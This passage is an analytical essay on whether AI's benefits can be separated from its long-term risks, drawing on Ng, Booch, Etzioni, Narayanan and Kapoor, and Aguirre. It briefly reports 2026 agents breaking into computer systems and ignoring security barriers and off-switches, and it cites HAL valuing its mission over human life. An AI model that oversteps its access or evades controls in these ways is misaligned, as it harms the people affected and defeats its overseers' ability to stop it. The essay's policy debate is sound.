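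In the best-known comparison, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, told a reporter that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars, according to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but nobody can work on it productively now. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, Ng added that almost all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he did expect advanced robots to take people's jobs.

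In *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, Grady Booch, a software engineer at IBM, draws a similar line between "super knowing" and "super doing". He says that HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, threatened its crew only because it controlled every part of their spacecraft. To threaten humanity, he argues, a superintelligent AI would need the same control over the whole world, and he thinks nobody is building an AI with that much control. He calls worrying about superintelligence now a "dangerous distraction" from questions such as how to organise society when it needs less human labour.

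At its strongest, the combined argument has five premises:

1. The AI systems that benefit people are intelligent but not autonomous.
2. The feared disasters require a system that is autonomous, broadly capable and in control of much of the world.
3. Greater intelligence does not produce autonomy, so nobody will create such a system just by improving the useful ones.
4. Such a system is decades away or more, and clear signs will appear early enough for people to prepare.
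5. Until then, work on the danger achieves little and takes attention away from present benefits and harms.

These premises support different kinds of separation. Two things are separable in concept if one could exist without the other, as a calculator can exist without ambitions. They are separable in time if one will arrive long before the other, as people will land on Mars long before they overcrowd it. They are separable in practice if the people who build, sell and regulate AI can advance one without advancing the other. Neither example is much evidence of separability in practice, which matters most to a government deciding what to fund or forbid.

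### Are the benefits separable in concept?

AlphaFold alone shows that a system can be very useful without acting. If Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI works, it would show the same for a system with very broad knowledge.

The second premise is less secure, because an AI can do harm without turning evil. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong that reprints one of Etzioni's articles with a critic's replies, argues that the worry is AI becoming competent, not evil. The agents that broke into computer systems in 2026 may only have been pursuing their assigned tasks too far. HAL is a similar case, since by Booch's own description it chose to value the mission people had given it over human life. HAL was also able to kill people on board while controlling only one spacecraft. Although an AI would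 need control of the whole world to destroy humanity, it could harm patients with control of one hospital's computers.

The first premise also has exceptions, including Booch's own project, whose intended benefit depends on an AI that acts without waiting for people. He was designing an AI for a mission to Mars, where a radio signal from Earth takes 13 minutes on average to arrive. A question and its answer would take 26 minutes, which is too long in an emergency, so he wanted to put mission control inside the spacecraft. He said engineers could already build systems that set goals, carry out plans and learn along the way.

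Booch could reply, correctly, that an AI in charge of one spacecraft is still very far from one in charge of the world, but that makes the difference one of how much control people delegate rather than one of kind. So the benefits that come from prediction can be separated in concept from the later concerns, but those that come from action can be separated only partly.

### Are they separable in time?

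Ng thought that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Etzioni was less extreme. He thought it reasonable to consider malevolent AI on a timescale of 50 or 100 years or more, according to Inverse. For evidence he surveyed leading AI researchers in 2016 about when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the 80 responses:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
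| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

The first ten years ended in 2026 and nobody has shown that a superintelligent system exists, so the respondents seem to have been right about that period. But three quarters of them expected superintelligence eventually, and the survey didn't ask about weaker systems that could also do damage. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, objects that Etzioni concentrated on surveys and did not address the explanation that made Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* influential.

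In 2020 Etzioni tried to make the dispute more empirical by proposing "canaries", warning signs that human-level AI was approaching. He wrote that if one appeared, people would still have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

Etzioni thought the most interesting sign would be an AI that formulates its own learning problems. For example, a teenager who wants to drive decides to take lessons, notices that she parked at the wrong angle, and practises parking. In machine learning, people did all of this except the final statistical step. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), he compared machines that "learn" to baby penguins that "fish" by eating what their parents bring them.

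His four signs have fared differently:

| Warning sign | What Etzioni asked for | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating learning problems | An AI that decides what to learn, collects and labels the data, and uses feedback | Partly met |
| Self-driving cars | Driving as well as a person, including in unusual situations | Partly met: driverless taxis exist, but no car can drive itself in all conditions |
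| AI doctors | Interviewing patients, weighing complications and consulting colleagues across a wide range of cases | Not shown for the whole job |
| Limited Turing tests | A substantive conversation on a rich topic | Met |

The conversational sign is the clearest. Etzioni had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on "because it is too large", and Alexa failed to identify what "it" referred to. Any leading chatbot can now identify this and discuss the trophy at length. Machines were already improving when he wrote. A commenter on the LessWrong post said that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had raised the best machine score on such sentences from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people.

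Learning problems are harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra formulated small ones on its own when it worked out the goals of the ARC-AGI-3 games, and agents can collect data and train other models when asked. But in the work that METR investigated at Anthropic, human researchers still set the direction. Etzioni called reading mammograms a narrow slice of a doctor's job, and an AI doctor would need to do far more.

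So at least one canary has collapsed. The LessWrong critic had pointed out a problem with waiting for this. Etzioni chose his signs to show that human-level AI was getting close, yet he also said they would leave plenty of time. Both can be true only if people can build the safeguards quickly. Suppose a safeguard takes six years to develop, and the first clear sign appears four years before people need it. Starting when the sign appears would leave them without the safeguard for two years, while starting three years before the sign would let them finish a year early.

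Chatbots could hold substantive conversations by about 2023, and three years later agents built on similar models were breaking into computer systems, despite whatever off-switches and limits their developers had in place. Etzioni could fairly answer that human-level AI still hasn't arrived, so people may yet have ample time, but these agents didn't have to match people at everything to cause trouble.

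He also rejected planning for very unlikely disasters, which he compared to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely it is that God exists. The same reasoning could justify almost anything. This is a good objection to arguments from infinite losses, but the critic replied that the probability at issue isn't tiny. People wear seat belts and buy home insurance to protect themselves from events that are unlikely on any given day.

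The computer scientist Stuart Russell has replied to Ng's Mars comparison that a better one would be moving all of humanity there without considering what people will breathe. Ng's best point was that nobody knew how to work on the problem productively. That was more persuasive in 2015 than it is now, because researchers can now study real agents that ignore security barriers instead of having to imagine them.

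### Are they separable in practice?

The systems behind today's benefits overlap heavily with the ones people worry about. Etzioni wrote in 2020 that researchers construct each AI system "manually and separately". If that were still true, a government could fund mammogram software and refuse to fund autonomous agents. Now a single model can explain a blood test, translate a lease and, with a suitable harness, work through a software project for days. Improving its reasoning for one of these purposes will usually improve it for the others.

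A company can separate the uses by limiting the harness, but only until it publishes the model's weights. Some uses are hard to separate even in principle, because a system that finds a security flaw for its owner to fix has also found a flaw that somebody could exploit.

Commercial pressure makes it harder to separate the benefits from the later concerns, since users want work done and often find supervision expensive, as Gwern predicted. Customers and insurers can push in the other direction, and the law can make a company pay for the damage its agents cause. But people seem to supervise less once AI speeds up the work. At the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as output rose.

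Another objection is that safeguards built too early will be the wrong ones. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) points out that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have made sense to prepare for factories but been futile to try to predict electricity or computers. This is a strong reason not to write detailed rules for superintelligence now. It is a weaker objection to access controls, monitoring and reliable ways to stop an agent, because people need these for agents they already have.

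Safety research can also produce benefits. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, observes that anyone who deploys self-driving cars or AI doctors will already have had to solve limited versions of the safety problem, though it leaves open whether those solutions would work for AGI. RAND (2026) notes that the value of AI depends on how much of its benefit remains after the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. If a hospital's scheduling agent saves $2 million a year and causes one $5 million accident every two years, the hospital loses $500,000 a year on average. A safeguard that prevented the accidents would be worth $2.5 million a year, more than the agent saves.

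### AI as a normal technology

The best recent defence of pursuing the benefits without extraordinary precautions is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It describes a world in which people and organisations remain in control of advanced AI, and in which controlling AI makes up a growing share of people's jobs. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and say only that people should treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that it is unimportant.

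Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that benefits and risks both arise when people deploy AI, not when researchers develop it. A new ability has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. In slides based on their essay, Narayanan gives the example of language models, which were built into AI code editors that individuals then used to make simple apps. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. A highly capable system would still have only the power that people gave it, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against treating AGI as a milestone.

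There is good evidence that some of these stages are slow. According to the guide, hardly anyone used OpenAI's "thinking" models for nearly a year after their release, until GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the mid-twentieth century. Demirer and colleagues found that software releases rose only modestly despite a huge rise in code, which fits the same pattern.

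However, slow economic effects don't guarantee slow harm. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they write that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A criminal can use an AI system on the day of its release, even if a hospital may spend two years approving it. Their case for safety therefore rests on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, and on their belief that people can control AI without first giving it the right values.

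The guide says readers can accept the economic argument and reject the safety argument without contradiction. This helps because much of the evidence for the essay is about adoption. The safety argument needs evidence that people can keep control of capable agents, and the guide says only that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The break-ins of 2026 make that look optimistic, although they may be better evidence that companies neglected known precautions than that control is difficult.

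AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly. It also denies that one can set aside a category of "speculative" risks, or leave a risk until it becomes more immediate. Kapoor and Narayanan have updated their view of what agents can do. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system from one prompt for $916.92. In their newsletter, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noted that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had not released the code, but they acknowledged growing evidence that agents can do certain tasks with little or no supervision for very long periods. The essay's framework doesn't require AI to be weak, so this evidence doesn't refute it, but the framework now depends more on the claim that controls outside the system will be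 enough.

### Restricting only the dangerous combination

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, tries to turn the conceptual separation of benefits from risks into policy. He argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under his proposal, society could keep AlphaFold and driverless cars, which lack generality, along with many general tools, but would not build systems that are strong in all three.

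Aguirre proposes stricter safety requirements and heavier legal liability for systems as they combine more of these properties. He would also cap the computation developers may use, with a limit of 10^27 arithmetic operations for training. This training limit is 100 times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and far above what AlphaFold needed.

The plan would probably protect the benefits of narrow AI very well, but its effect on general-purpose models is less certain. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, the number that Nvidia's chief executive mentioned for Astra, and each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second. Together the chips would perform 10^20 operations a second and reach the cap of 10^27 operations after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The cap would therefore be close to the amount of computation used in today's largest projects, and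 future assistants might have to improve without much more.

Coding agents are harder still to classify, because they already have a good deal of all three properties. The limits on autonomy that would make them safer could also rule out projects like the rewriting of Bun. A regulator could set limits by use, allowing an agent to edit code in a closed environment but not to run a company's finances. That seems workable for companies that host their own models, but much less so for models that anyone can download. Aguirre's proposal shows that a society willing to enforce limits could separate most present benefits from the most dangerous systems, but the limits would have to cover how people use general models as well as which models they build.

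### Does talk of future risk distract from present harm?

Etzioni, like Booch, believed that fear of superintelligence distracts people from real problems such as unemployment, privacy and unfair algorithms. The claim is that concern about the future competes with concern about the present, and that addressing them takes different work.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputed the second part in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They thought researchers had wrongly split into near-term and long-term camps and should pay more attention to what connects the two sets of concerns. Work on making systems robust and understandable can help with both, and decisions that governments and companies make now may constrain what they can do later.

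In a 2020 paper, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions: whether a concern involves present or more advanced capabilities, whether its effects come soon or much later, how certain they are, and how extreme they could be. Facial recognition cameras use existing technology, but a city that installs them could start surveillance that outlasts several governments. An AI-assisted cyberattack could happen this week and still have extreme effects. Etzioni's argument is most plausible for concerns that involve more advanced capabilities and have distant, speculative effects, and many concerns about agents no longer fit that description.

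People can also cooperate without settling these questions. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. One person may want companies to report AI accidents because patients are being harmed now, and another because the reports might give early warning of a catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that both they and their opponents support. They add that they had yet to see the US government take concrete action on any of these, so agreement alone isn't enough.

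Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of existential risk makes people care less about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose their hypotheses after seeing the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about various risks.

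Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. People also remained considerably more worried about immediate harms than existential ones. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that worrying about one risk drives out worry about another.

It is weaker evidence about institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but research budgets and legislative time are limited. Reading a few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of campaigning. To find out whether long-term concerns displace present ones in research or politics, someone would have to study grants and legislation. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, points out that even Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against preparing for distant risks doesn't apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

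### What would slowing down cost?

In 2026, some calls to slow frontier development came from inside the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that it would likely be good if people could "elegantly slow" the development of AI to gain time to deal with its implications. He added that there is no coordinated global slowdown, so powerful technology keeps arriving. If one company stops and its rivals don't, the world may gain very little time and the cautious company will lose its lead.

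Another objection is that restrictions take useful tools away from everyone to stop a few people from misusing them. Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with encryption, which the US government tried to restrict because criminals could use it to hide their messages. Courts and officials eventually lifted those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also argue that no physical bottleneck limits the spread of AI the way enriched uranium limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. They therefore think governments should focus on resilience, for example by helping hospitals find their own security flaws and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

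A few months could still be valuable if defenders used them well, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. Their objection is also mainly to restrictions on what companies may release, which is different from developing new models more slowly. What people would lose depends a great deal on which measure a government chose:

| Measure | Benefits people would keep | Benefits they would lose or delay |
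|---|---|---|
| Pause training runs above a certain size | Everything existing systems do, and most new narrow systems | Whatever larger models would have added |
| Limit how independently general models may act | Predictions, answers and closely supervised work | Some large projects that would take people too long to supervise |
| Restrict access to existing general models | Narrow systems, and general models for approved users | Everyday help for everyone else |

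A pause on the largest training runs would take away almost nothing that people have now, but it would delay future benefits, and that delay could be serious. If a future model would lead to a treatment that saved 10,000 lives a year, a two-year delay would mean 20,000 more deaths. Nobody knows whether the next model would lead to such a treatment or cause a disaster, so people who weigh these possibilities differently can reasonably disagree about a pause.

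Developers could also keep making agents built on existing models more capable during a pause by changing their harnesses. A different harness greatly raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with no further training. A government that wanted to hold the risk steady would therefore also have to limit the harnesses and permissions that people give agents.
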